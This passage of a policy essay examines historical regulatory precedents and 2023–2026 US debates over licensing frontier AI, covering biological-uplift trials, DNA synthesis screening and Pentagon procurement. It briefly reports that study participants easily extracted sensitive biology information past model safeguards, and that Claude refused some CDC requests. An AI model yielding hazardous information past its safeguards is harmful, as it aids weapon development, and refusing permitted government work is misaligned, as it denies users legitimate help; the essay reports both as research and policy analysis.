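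The agencies needed time to make the system work. They published interim rules in December 2002. In November 2003 they amended the rules to allow provisional certificates and provisional access, according to the Federal Register's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2005). This change suggests that approvals were running late. The Agriculture Department's final rule followed in March 2005. By 2009 about 12,000 people at 400 facilities had clearance to work with 82 agents, according to The Scientist's *Biosecurity rules under review*, and scientists had a wide range of complaints. In 2010 President Obama told the agencies to concentrate on the most dangerous agents and consider shortening the list.

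This is the closest of the older regimes to licensing access to an AI model, because it approves users rather than products. It works partly because the government can list the organisms and laboratories can lock them up, but nobody can lock up a model whose weights are public.

### Gene splicing: most of a law, and then none

In the 1970s researchers learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some warned that the work might create something dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines in June 1976. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982) reports that other federal funding agencies adopted them and most companies chose to comply. But companies without federal funding could legally ignore them.

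A federal law covering everyone looked likely. Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard and MIT had agreed to pause some experiments, passed its own ordinance in February 1977. The next month, a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives (1977) held a hearing on three bills. Time's *Doomsday* described federal legislation as impending and likely to bind industrial laboratories.

Then the scientific case weakened. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article hostile to regulation, recounts that by April several scientists who had helped create the guidelines had decided their original fears were greatly overstated. In June, 137 participants at a scientific conference signed a letter opposing Senator Edward Kennedy's bill. Congress tried again in 1978 but could not agree on whether federal rules would displace local ones (preemption). The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*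 describes a House bill with a strong federal override and a Senate bill without one, because Kennedy wanted cities to be free to set stricter rules. A House chairman had asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a version, which staff members said contained procedural errors.

No bill became law. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes this to divisions in Congress, where some members wanted strong penalties and others trusted scientists or local governments. The NIH did not want the bills because its director, Fredrickson, feared that inflexible laws would stifle the research. His *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* describes the revision of the guidelines, which was completed in December 1978.

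Congress could leave the matter there because nobody had been hurt and NIH funding already gave the government influence over most of the field. Private investors pay for most frontier AI development, so conditions on research grants would cover a much smaller share of it.

### Three Mile Island and Bhopal

The Three Mile Island accident began on March 28, 1979, with a minor fault. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of emergency cooling water. About half the reactor's core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* puts the average extra dose for the two million people nearby at about one millirem, compared with six for a chest X-ray, and reports no detectable effects on health.

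Congress did not need to create a licensing requirement after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because the plant was already licensed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licenses for a time and did not grant another full-power license until August 1980. It tightened operator training and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. It also set up an office to study operating data, after finding that similar malfunctions at other plants had gone largely unnoticed. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police itself.

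Some of the new conditions had large effects. One required an evacuation plan for everyone within ten miles, which normally needed help from state and local officials. New York refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and the owner eventually agreed not to run it. Massachusetts tried the same tactic against Seabrook, across the border in New Hampshire, but in 1988 the Commission decided that it could assess a plan drawn up by the utility alone. Seabrook's owners had applied for a construction permit in 1973 and received an operating license in 1990. The much smaller Yankee Rowe plant had needed four years, from 1956 to 1960. Seabrook and Yankee Rowe both went through the licensing system of 1954, so it may be hard to tell from the wording of an AI statute how strict licensing will be after an accident.

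Bhopal is a better test of whether a disaster leads to licensing, because American chemical plants had no equivalent of a reactor license. In December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and killed thousands of people. The danger was also evident in the United States. Union Carbide made the same chemical in Institute, West Virginia, where a leak of other substances in August 1985 sent more than 100 people to the hospital.

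In October 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. Plants had to tell local emergency planners about their hazardous chemicals and report accidental releases, and many manufacturers had to report each year how much of certain toxic substances they had released. The act did not require any of them to get permission to operate. Several states and cities already had right-to-know laws, so disclosure was a readily available remedy. This fits Kingdon's claim that Congress tends to adopt something close to an existing proposal, and it suggests that an AI disaster could produce a reporting law if reporting bills were further along than the alternatives.

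### Chemical security: a regime that expired

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials worried that terrorists might blow up a chemical plant or steal chemicals to make a bomb. In 2006, Congress created the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards program. Plants had to report their stocks of certain chemicals, and plants that the government judged high-risk had to adopt a security plan and accept inspections. The program was weaker than a license, since it mostly covered plants that were already running.

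Congress gave the program only temporary authority. It extended that authority four times with bipartisan support, HSToday reports, and chemical manufacturers wanted the program to continue. The program covered about 3,300 facilities in 2023, according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. That July the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but the Senate did not take up the bill before its summer recess, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Senator Rand Paul called the program a burden in a floor speech two days before it expired. The Congressional Research Service (2023) also mentions members' doubts about the program's effectiveness, cost and overlap with other rules.

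The program lapsed on July 28. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran it, announced in *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Statutes* that it could no longer inspect plants or enforce their security plans. Its director told Bloomberg Law that the risk grew every day (*Terrorist Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap*, 2023). 3E, a chemical-compliance firm, describes a later attempt to revive the program through the annual defense bill.

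The program expired even though almost nobody in Congress had voted against it and no failure had discredited it. Congress must act again to extend a temporary law, and a few objections at the end of a session can prevent that. An AI licensing law with an expiry date would have the same weakness, especially if it worked well enough for people to stop worrying.

### The danger of studying only the successes

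Finding out whether a condition leads to licensing requires cases in which the condition was present and no license followed. The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 and the pathogen law of 2002 are not enough on their own. There were victims, an existing proposal and an agency available to carry it out in all three cases, and all three produced licensing. The gene-splicing bills failed although several versions were ready, and no license followed Bhopal, which killed far more people than the elixir and the anthrax letters combined.

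Comparative research supports this caution. *Policy Shock* (2017), a book on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in industrialized democracies, finds that responses range from tighter standards and reorganized agencies to cosmetic measures that disguise inaction. Its concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), notes that people often observe that crises lead to regulation. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) traces this pattern to nineteenth-century mining and railroad accidents. But Wiener (2014) concluded that crises lead to regulatory change only "sometimes", and suggested that much depends on how surprising the event is and whether the public can identify a victim and a villain. A disaster may therefore cause more outrage in a society that has become safer, because it is more surprising there.

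A study that starts from crises avoids the researcher's mistake but leaves out licensing that came without a crisis, such as that of atomic energy in 1954. It would also leave out most near misses in unregulated industries, which often leave no public record. In 1975 a technician using a lighted candle to look for air leaks started a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that nearly disabled one unit's safety equipment. The accident is well documented because nuclear plants already had a regulator.

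The table covers the cases from both periods, including the drug and aviation laws.

| Precedent | Visible victims | Gap in existing law | Bill already drafted | Agency able to run it | Industry's position | Delay | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft, 1926 | Some, not decisive | No federal rules | Yes, several had failed | No, Congress created a bureau | Wanted it | No single event | Licenses for planes and pilots |
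| Drugs, 1938 | 105 deaths | Untested drugs were legal | Yes, but licensing clause came late | Yes, FDA | Fought early bills, then mostly settled | 8 months | Safety review before sale |
| Atomic energy, 1954 | None | Law shut out private firms | Unused license clause from 1946 | Yes, Atomic Energy Commission | Wanted access, wary of costs | No event | Reactor licenses |
| Aviation, 1958 | 128 deaths, then 49 and 12 | No control of much airspace | Yes, an official plan | Partly, existing bodies merged | Little open opposition | 26 months from first crash, 3 from last | New agency; existing licenses continued |
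| Drugs, 1962 | Thousands, mostly abroad | Weak control of trials | Yes | Yes, FDA | Opposed | 3 months from front-page story | Explicit approval and proof of effectiveness |
| Gene splicing, 1976–78 | None | Guidelines did not bind private firms | Yes, several | Doubtful, NIH was a funder | Firms mostly complied; many scientists opposed bills | No law | Conditions on funding |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No detectable injuries | Weak rules on operators | Not needed | Yes, Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Set up its own watchdog | Months to years | Stricter license conditions |
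| Bhopal, 1984 | Thousands, in India | No general duty to disclose | For disclosure, not licensing | Yes, for disclosure | Resisted broad reporting | 22 months | Disclosure duties |
| Pathogen transfers, 1996 | None | Transfers needed no approval | Added to a terrorism bill | Partly, CDC was new to the task | Microbiologists favored oversight | About a year | Registration for transfers |
| Pathogen possession, 2002 | 5 deaths | Possession was mostly legal | Yes, since the 1990s | Yes, CDC | Microbiologists in favor | 8 months | Registration and background checks |
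| Chemical security, 2006 | None at a chemical plant | Few federal security rules | Yes, several | No, program was new | Supported its renewal | 5 years after 2001 attacks | Security plans; lapsed in 2023 |

Victims were neither necessary for a license nor enough to produce one. Four other conditions fit the record better:

1. Officials can point to something dangerous that is legal and that a license would stop, or to something useful that only a license would allow.
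2. Someone has already drafted a proposal to which Congress can add a licensing clause.
3. Something gives Congress a reason to act now. This was the elixir in 1938 and the anthrax letters in 2001, but it was an arrest in 1995 and Soviet competition in the early 1950s.
4. The affected industry or profession accepts the license, or the public is alarmed enough by actual victims to overcome its resistance.

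A capable agency made licensing easier but was not essential, since Congress created one for aviation in 1926.

This is weak evidence. The four conditions can combine in 16 ways, and there are only 11 cases, several of which are related. The 1962 drug law amended the 1938 law, and the pathogen rules of 2002 extended those of 1996. The cases are also well known, and many of the table's entries are matters of judgment. The conditions fit partly because they come from the same cases. The third condition is especially open to Mucciaroni's objection to Kingdon, since anyone looking back at a new law can find some reason why Congress acted when it did.

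The best comparison is within the pathogen case, before and after the anthrax letters. In 1999 there was already a regulatory gap, a proposal to close it, an agency to do so and support from microbiologists, but Congress did not act. It passed a law within eight months of the letters. But the letters, which killed five people, came only weeks after September 11, so nobody can tell how much they would have influenced Congress in a calmer year.

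The fourth condition is the easiest to test on AI. It would be disproved if Congress passed a licensing law over the leading developers' opposition before any model had visibly harmed people.

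## 2023 to 2025: licensing leaves the agenda, and biological warnings do not restore it

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress to license companies like his own. By 2025 he had changed his mind, and the White House had turned against regulating AI. That same year two leading developers said they could no longer rule out that their models would seriously help someone make a biological weapon. Altman had once suggested that ability as a good threshold for licensing, but Congress did not act on the warnings.

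### The high point and the retreat

Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023 that he would create an agency to license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and take the license away from companies that broke its safety standards. The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a one-page framework that September. Under it, an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and of AI for risky uses such as facial recognition. License holders would have to test models before release, manage their risks and report incidents. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported the idea. IBM's witness at the May hearing preferred regulating particular uses of AI, and open-source developers objected that only rich companies could afford a license.

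Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed that October, required companies to tell the government about very large training runs and share the results of their safety tests, but it did not require a license or any other government approval to release a model. In April 2024 four senators led by Mitt Romney proposed a narrower license, which would have depended only on whether a model had enough safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear misuse. They turned the plan into a bill in December, weeks before the session ended and Romney retired.

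President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In May, Altman told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before release. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July, treated regulation mainly as an obstacle to beating China. It called for CAISI to test frontier models for national-security risks, but gave the agency no power to block their release. By then, hardly anyone in power wanted the proposals of 2023 and 2024.

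### What people said would bring licensing back

At the 2023 hearing, Altman said that the models of the day did not need a license. He preferred to start licensing when models reached certain capabilities, and said the ability to help create novel biological agents would be "a great threshold". In July 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the same subcommittee that he saw a substantial risk, extrapolating from the systems of the time, that within two or three years (between mid-2025 and mid-2026) AI could "fill in all the missing pieces" for people planning large biological attacks.

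Others expected the government to act for different reasons. In its October 2024 post *The case for targeted regulation*, Anthropic argued that delay might lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation", presumably after something had gone wrong. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that the national-security state would step in and that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project". This would go well beyond licensing, but his prediction did not depend on anyone being hurt first.

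Skeptics asked for better evidence. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, argued for focusing on marginal risk, which is how much harm a model makes possible beyond what people can already do with, for example, a search engine. California Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed a state AI safety bill in September 2024, also wanted rules based on evidence of what models can do, though he agreed that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe".

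Altman and Amodei said when the government should act, without predicting that it would. Still, they had named biological capability as a reason for strict oversight two years before their own companies reported that they might have reached it.

### The companies' precautions in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which it had reserved for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had concluded that it could not rule out this ability in Opus 4, but not that the model had it.

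Some of the evidence came from tests of "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from a model compared with existing tools. In these tests, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, some with a model's help and some without. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, lists an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model. Sonnet 4 came out the same day as Opus 4, under the ordinary level of protection.

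OpenAI made a similar decision on July 17, when it released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the system as having "High" biological capability, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies added automated filters to block dangerous requests, and Anthropic tightened security around its model's weights.

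The two companies treated doubt as a reason for precaution, so in effect they adopted the burden of proof that a license would impose. But they chose the tests and judged the results themselves, and they put both products on sale without needing outside permission.

### What the trials found

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). It was much less clear whether a beginner could use such answers to do laboratory work. The studies that had put people in a laboratory were very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists an eight-person study by Anthropic that found no evidence of uplift, and a pilot with five people in each group whose results favored AI but were too few to be conclusive. In a 2024 planning exercise with 15 teams, access to a model made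 no significant difference.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally filter dangerous requests. Each person had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through five tasks that together imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one common in gene therapy. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and the staff who graded their samples did not know which group had produced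 them.

Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, a difference well within chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 smaller steps into which the researchers divided four of the tasks.

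The researchers pooled the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. This is a useful upper limit, but the trial was too small to reveal much about smaller effects. Its planners had assumed that about 19% of people would finish without AI and 40% with it. Because so few finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

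Some of the difficulty came from how people used the models. The models gave participants good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave them wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, and beginners could not easily spot these errors. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Computer-based experiments gave a much more alarming result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (uncertainty range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison, although the experts had at most 30 minutes for each question.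 About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

Even so, most answers seem to have been wrong. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* puts the underlying accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them. The study also used questions with known answers, and in part of it the same ten people alternated between working with and without AI.

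Both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so weaker models probably do not explain the disappointing laboratory result. AI could give beginners better answers without making them much better at the physical work. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), reaches a similar view, but also reports a demonstration that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from purchased DNA. The demonstration had no comparison group, so it does not show how much better users do with a model than without one.

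Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices using the same models. This suggests that unskilled users limited what the models could do, and newer systems rely less on their users. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that AI agents can increasingly operate specialized biological design software by themselves, which makes the software accessible to more people and lets experts test many more designs. The essay *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that researchers have been studying the wrong people, because AI will help experts first and that help matters more for the worst outcomes. Both points are consistent with the laboratory trial, but they make its result less reassuring about models released since.

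The newest trial is inconclusive. Reflection, an AI developer, tested whether an early version of its Beam model helped a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, a rival model, did. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, the study was small, its result was not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Earlier trials measured how much AI helped beyond what people could find on the internet, but this one measured how much a new model helped beyond a model people already had. Each release could pass this kind of test while the total help available kept growing.

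### Why this did not bring back licensing

An advocate of licensing in 2025 could cite the worries of two companies, but no trial in which AI had clearly enabled beginners to do dangerous laboratory work. When the large trial appeared in February 2026, its main result, 5.2% against 6.6%, favored the skeptics. The argument about statistical power would have taken longer to explain to a senator.

Congress also had no victims of AI-enabled biological harm to point to, only forecasts. After the elixir deaths of 1937 and the anthrax letters of 2001, it had been able to name the people harmed and describe what happened to them.

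The companies' precautions also made a law seem less necessary. The most capable American developers had already added safeguards, so a license would have changed most for companies that refused to, including foreign companies that publish their weights and are hard for Congress to reach. The government could still have made the safeguards mandatory, since voluntary ones may not last, but it is hard to make that seem urgent when no company has yet broken its promise.

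Congress and the White House could also intervene in DNA synthesis. A person with a harmful design on a computer still has to turn it into physical genetic material, and many laboratories buy that material from companies that make DNA to order. These companies can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe synthesis as the main chokepoint for stopping misuse.

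Screening of synthetic DNA began separately from AI licensing. Scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and the federal government issued its first voluntary guidance for suppliers in 2010, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Biden's AI order covered both subjects, directing the government to reduce the misuse of synthetic DNA and placing demands on AI developers, according to a letter from Senator Ossoff's office (2026). Trump revoked the whole order, but his administration soon returned to screening in a May 2025 order on biological research. His AI Action Plan also supported screening, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*.

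So an administration that rejected general limits on AI accepted the biological danger and chose to regulate DNA synthesis instead. This was politically easier, because screening does not slow the training of models and applies to a much smaller industry whose leading firms wanted rules. AI companies could also support it easily, since the requirement would fall on other firms. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter that DNA manufacturers also signed.

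### DNA screening in late 2026

An April 2024 framework required scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* explains that screening was due to begin in April 2025 for sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA, and to extend to sequences of at least 50 in October 2026. Trump's May 2025 order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but they missed that deadline by 15 months.

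The White House issued the replacement on November 5, 2026. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Suppliers must also check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must block unapproved jobs. An institution that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

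Certification is close to a license for a supplier that wants federally funded customers. But the government enforces the rule through its research grants, as it did with the gene-splicing guidelines, so private companies and individuals who take no federal money can ignore it. *A risk-based framework* cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

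A later administration can also rewrite the policy, and NIST's work depends on money that Congress has not guaranteed. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*, quotes several American specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have enough money for work due so soon. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rule leaves older benchtop machines in use and does not cover other ways of altering organisms. Foreign suppliers are another weakness. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify.

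Only Congress can cover the whole American market. A House bill from April 2025 offered voluntary standards, an approach the House Science Committee's *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* describes as biosecurity "without regulation". In January 2026, Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, which would require every supplier that sells to American customers to screen and would test whether the screening works. A House bill on the same subject went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on August 31, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI hopes sponsors will merge the Senate and House bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

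Mehta and Hopkins use Kingdon's theory to argue that a policy window has opened for screening. They count 18 government actions on screening in the four years from 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. But most of these are reports, letters, orders and bills that have not passed. Mucciaroni's objection to Kingdon applies here, because this much activity will look like an open window whether or not a law follows.

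The screening bills also suggest that AI licensing was far from passing on biological grounds. Screening has bipartisan sponsors, support from the industry it would regulate and an easily explained gap in the law to fill, but three years after the first Senate bill, no screening statute covers private buyers. Controls on possessing pathogens had similarly stalled before the anthrax letters. Licensing AI models on the same evidence would have been harder, because the leading developers opposed it and the danger was less certain.

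### What would count as clear uplift

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a trial with novice employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, defines real uplift as AI raising an unskilled person's abilities enough to do complex laboratory work competently. This standard is stricter than a ratio of success rates. A model that raises the success rate from 1% to 4% quadruples it, but 96 people in 100 still fail. An increase from 20% to 40% only doubles the rate, but it adds 20 successes per 100 attempts rather than three.

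A convincing trial would measure physical work with harmless organisms, follow the whole process, and compare people using the newest models with people using older models and people using the internet. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they tested the tasks separately. If a more complete trial found something like the 19% against 40% they had planned for, and another research team replicated it, the result would be hard to dismiss.

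Such a trial would be expensive and slow. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a standard calculation shows that the trial would need more than 400 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 2025 trial held its last session in August, and its results came out the following February, by which time the companies had released newer models. Measuring uplift for experts might be harder still, because there are fewer of them and they already succeed more often.

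Steph Guerra objects to waiting at all. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) calls for layered defenses before AI-enabled weapons become "demonstrably effective". The article appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* after researchers had used AI to produce new viruses. Waiting for evidence does not necessarily mean waiting for an attack, which would be the final proof, because a good trial could in principle give warning first. In practice, the history of pathogen controls supports Guerra, since Congress closed a known gap only after people had died.

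A license that put the burden of proof on the developer would avoid that wait. In May 2025 Anthropic could not have shown that Opus 4 without its new safeguards gave no serious help to weapon makers, so a regulator could have kept it off the market until the safeguards were ready. But the same rule could have blocked the model after a trial in which people using it, with its filters switched off, were no more likely to finish the work than people without it. How harmful that mistake would be depends on how useful the model is to everyone else, which none of these trials was designed to measure.

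## 2025 to 2026: whether defense procurement could become a license

The Pentagon doesn't need a licensing law to refuse to buy an AI model that fails its tests. If enough companies depended on its contracts, its purchasing terms might bind AI developers about as firmly as a license would. Congress moved in this direction in December 2025 by telling the Pentagon to set security requirements for the AI it buys. Two months later the Pentagon used its buying power to demand that Anthropic drop restrictions on its model Claude, and declared the company a national-security risk for refusing.

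### How a purchasing rule could spread

If the Pentagon bought AI only from developers whose security an outside assessor had certified, its main contractors would have to demand the same certificate from their own suppliers or risk losing their contracts. Developers would lose a large market without the certificate. Those that qualified might find it cheaper to run one secure operation than two, so their ordinary customers would get the same protection. Selling an uncertified model would still be legal, but few large developers would choose to do it.

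Freshfields, a law firm, thinks defense cybersecurity rules have already worked partly this way. Some contractors accepted the terms without spending the time and money to comply, but those that invested early gained a competitive advantage. The firm expects something similar with AI. ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for the AI requirements, also argues that they give vendors a commercial reason to make their products secure.

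The closest working example is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the Pentagon announced in 2019. Contractors that handled sensitive unclassified information already had to meet 110 security requirements, but mostly vouched for their own compliance. Under CMMC, many of them would have to pass an outside assessment before winning a contract. In its 2024 rule, the Pentagon estimated that about 76,600 of some 221,000 companies would need one, and that it would cost a small company around $105,000 every three years, not counting the security measures themselves. Self-assessments became a contract condition in November 2025. Outside certification was due to start on November 10, 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026).

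There were too few assessors. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, counted around 100 that May and described long waits and high fees. To cover 76,600 companies in three years, each assessor would have had to assess about 255 companies a year. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*, reported that on July 13 the Pentagon halted the move to outside certification, kept the self-assessments and began a 60-day review. Singsit (2026), in *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors*, attributes the decision to concern about the burden on small contractors. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term fixes by late October.

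The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) would have been a license for defense work if it had required outside certification, but self-assessment is much weaker. In August, *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported that contractors doubted their own scores even as those scores reached a record high.

Still, the program seems to have changed what companies do. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey in which most respondents already had CMMC certification or were still working toward it, and few had changed their security spending. Redspin, which ran the survey, sells these assessments, so its respondents may be more interested in certification than most companies.

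The civilian counterpart for cloud services is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which began in 2011. Federal agencies are supposed to use only cloud services that have passed its security review. Passing can cost a company from a few hundred thousand to several million dollars, and the program took more than a decade to authorize its first 300 or so services. Congress wrote the program into law in December 2022 as part of that year's defense bill.

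Frontier developers already go through such reviews. Claude received FedRAMP's "High" authorization in June 2025, along with Pentagon approval for sensitive unclassified work. Anthropic also went through 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance. But these reviews mainly establish whether a system and its owner can keep the government's information safe, and they don't determine whether the model could help a member of the public make a weapon.

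FedRAMP also shows why a government standard may not spread to a company's other products. Cloud companies often run separate services for government customers, and Anthropic built Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security users. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude in 2025, the model refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to make special arrangements. If developers can vary a model's behavior by customer, the Pentagon's rules on behavior needn't affect anyone else. Rules on physical security would probably spread further, because the same employees and computers often handle both government and commercial models.

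### What Congress put in the defense bills

Most of the federal AI legislation that has passed since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 was part of the annual National Defense Authorization Act, according to Kraus (2026) in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. Congress treats the bill as must-pass, so proposals that would stall on their own can pass as part of it. The fiscal 2026 act, enacted on December 18, 2025, contained nearly two dozen AI provisions. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) notes that many of them aim to speed up the military's use of AI, while others require standards for that use.

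Section 1513 comes closest to a purchasing rule for frontier developers. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the section directs the Pentagon to write a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI it acquires, then add the framework to its contract regulations and to CMMC. The requirements would apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon. ARI says the requirements should protect against the theft of models and the poisoning of training data. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* says the Pentagon must tailor the requirements by weighing costs against benefits.

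Section 1513 doesn't bind any contractor until the Pentagon has written the framework and changed its contract rules. Congress tied the framework to CMMC about seven months before the Pentagon halted outside certification. If the framework joined CMMC without outside certification, developers might assess their own security.

Other sections concern the Pentagon's own conduct. Section 1512 required an AI security policy within 180 days and a report to Congress by August 31, 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*. Section 1533 creates a team to set mandatory assessment requirements for the models the military uses. Together with section 1513, these provisions could produce a serious approval process for military AI, but a developer whose model failed it could still release that model to the public.

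The fiscal 2027 bill looked unlikely to change that. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), but Congress still had to negotiate a final text. An early draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for the "rapid deployment" of AI models. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a separate proposal for new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. These measures might help officials learn more about the models they buy, but none amounts to a license.

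### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its public terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses" instead. Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, ordered similar language in every AI contract in January 2026.

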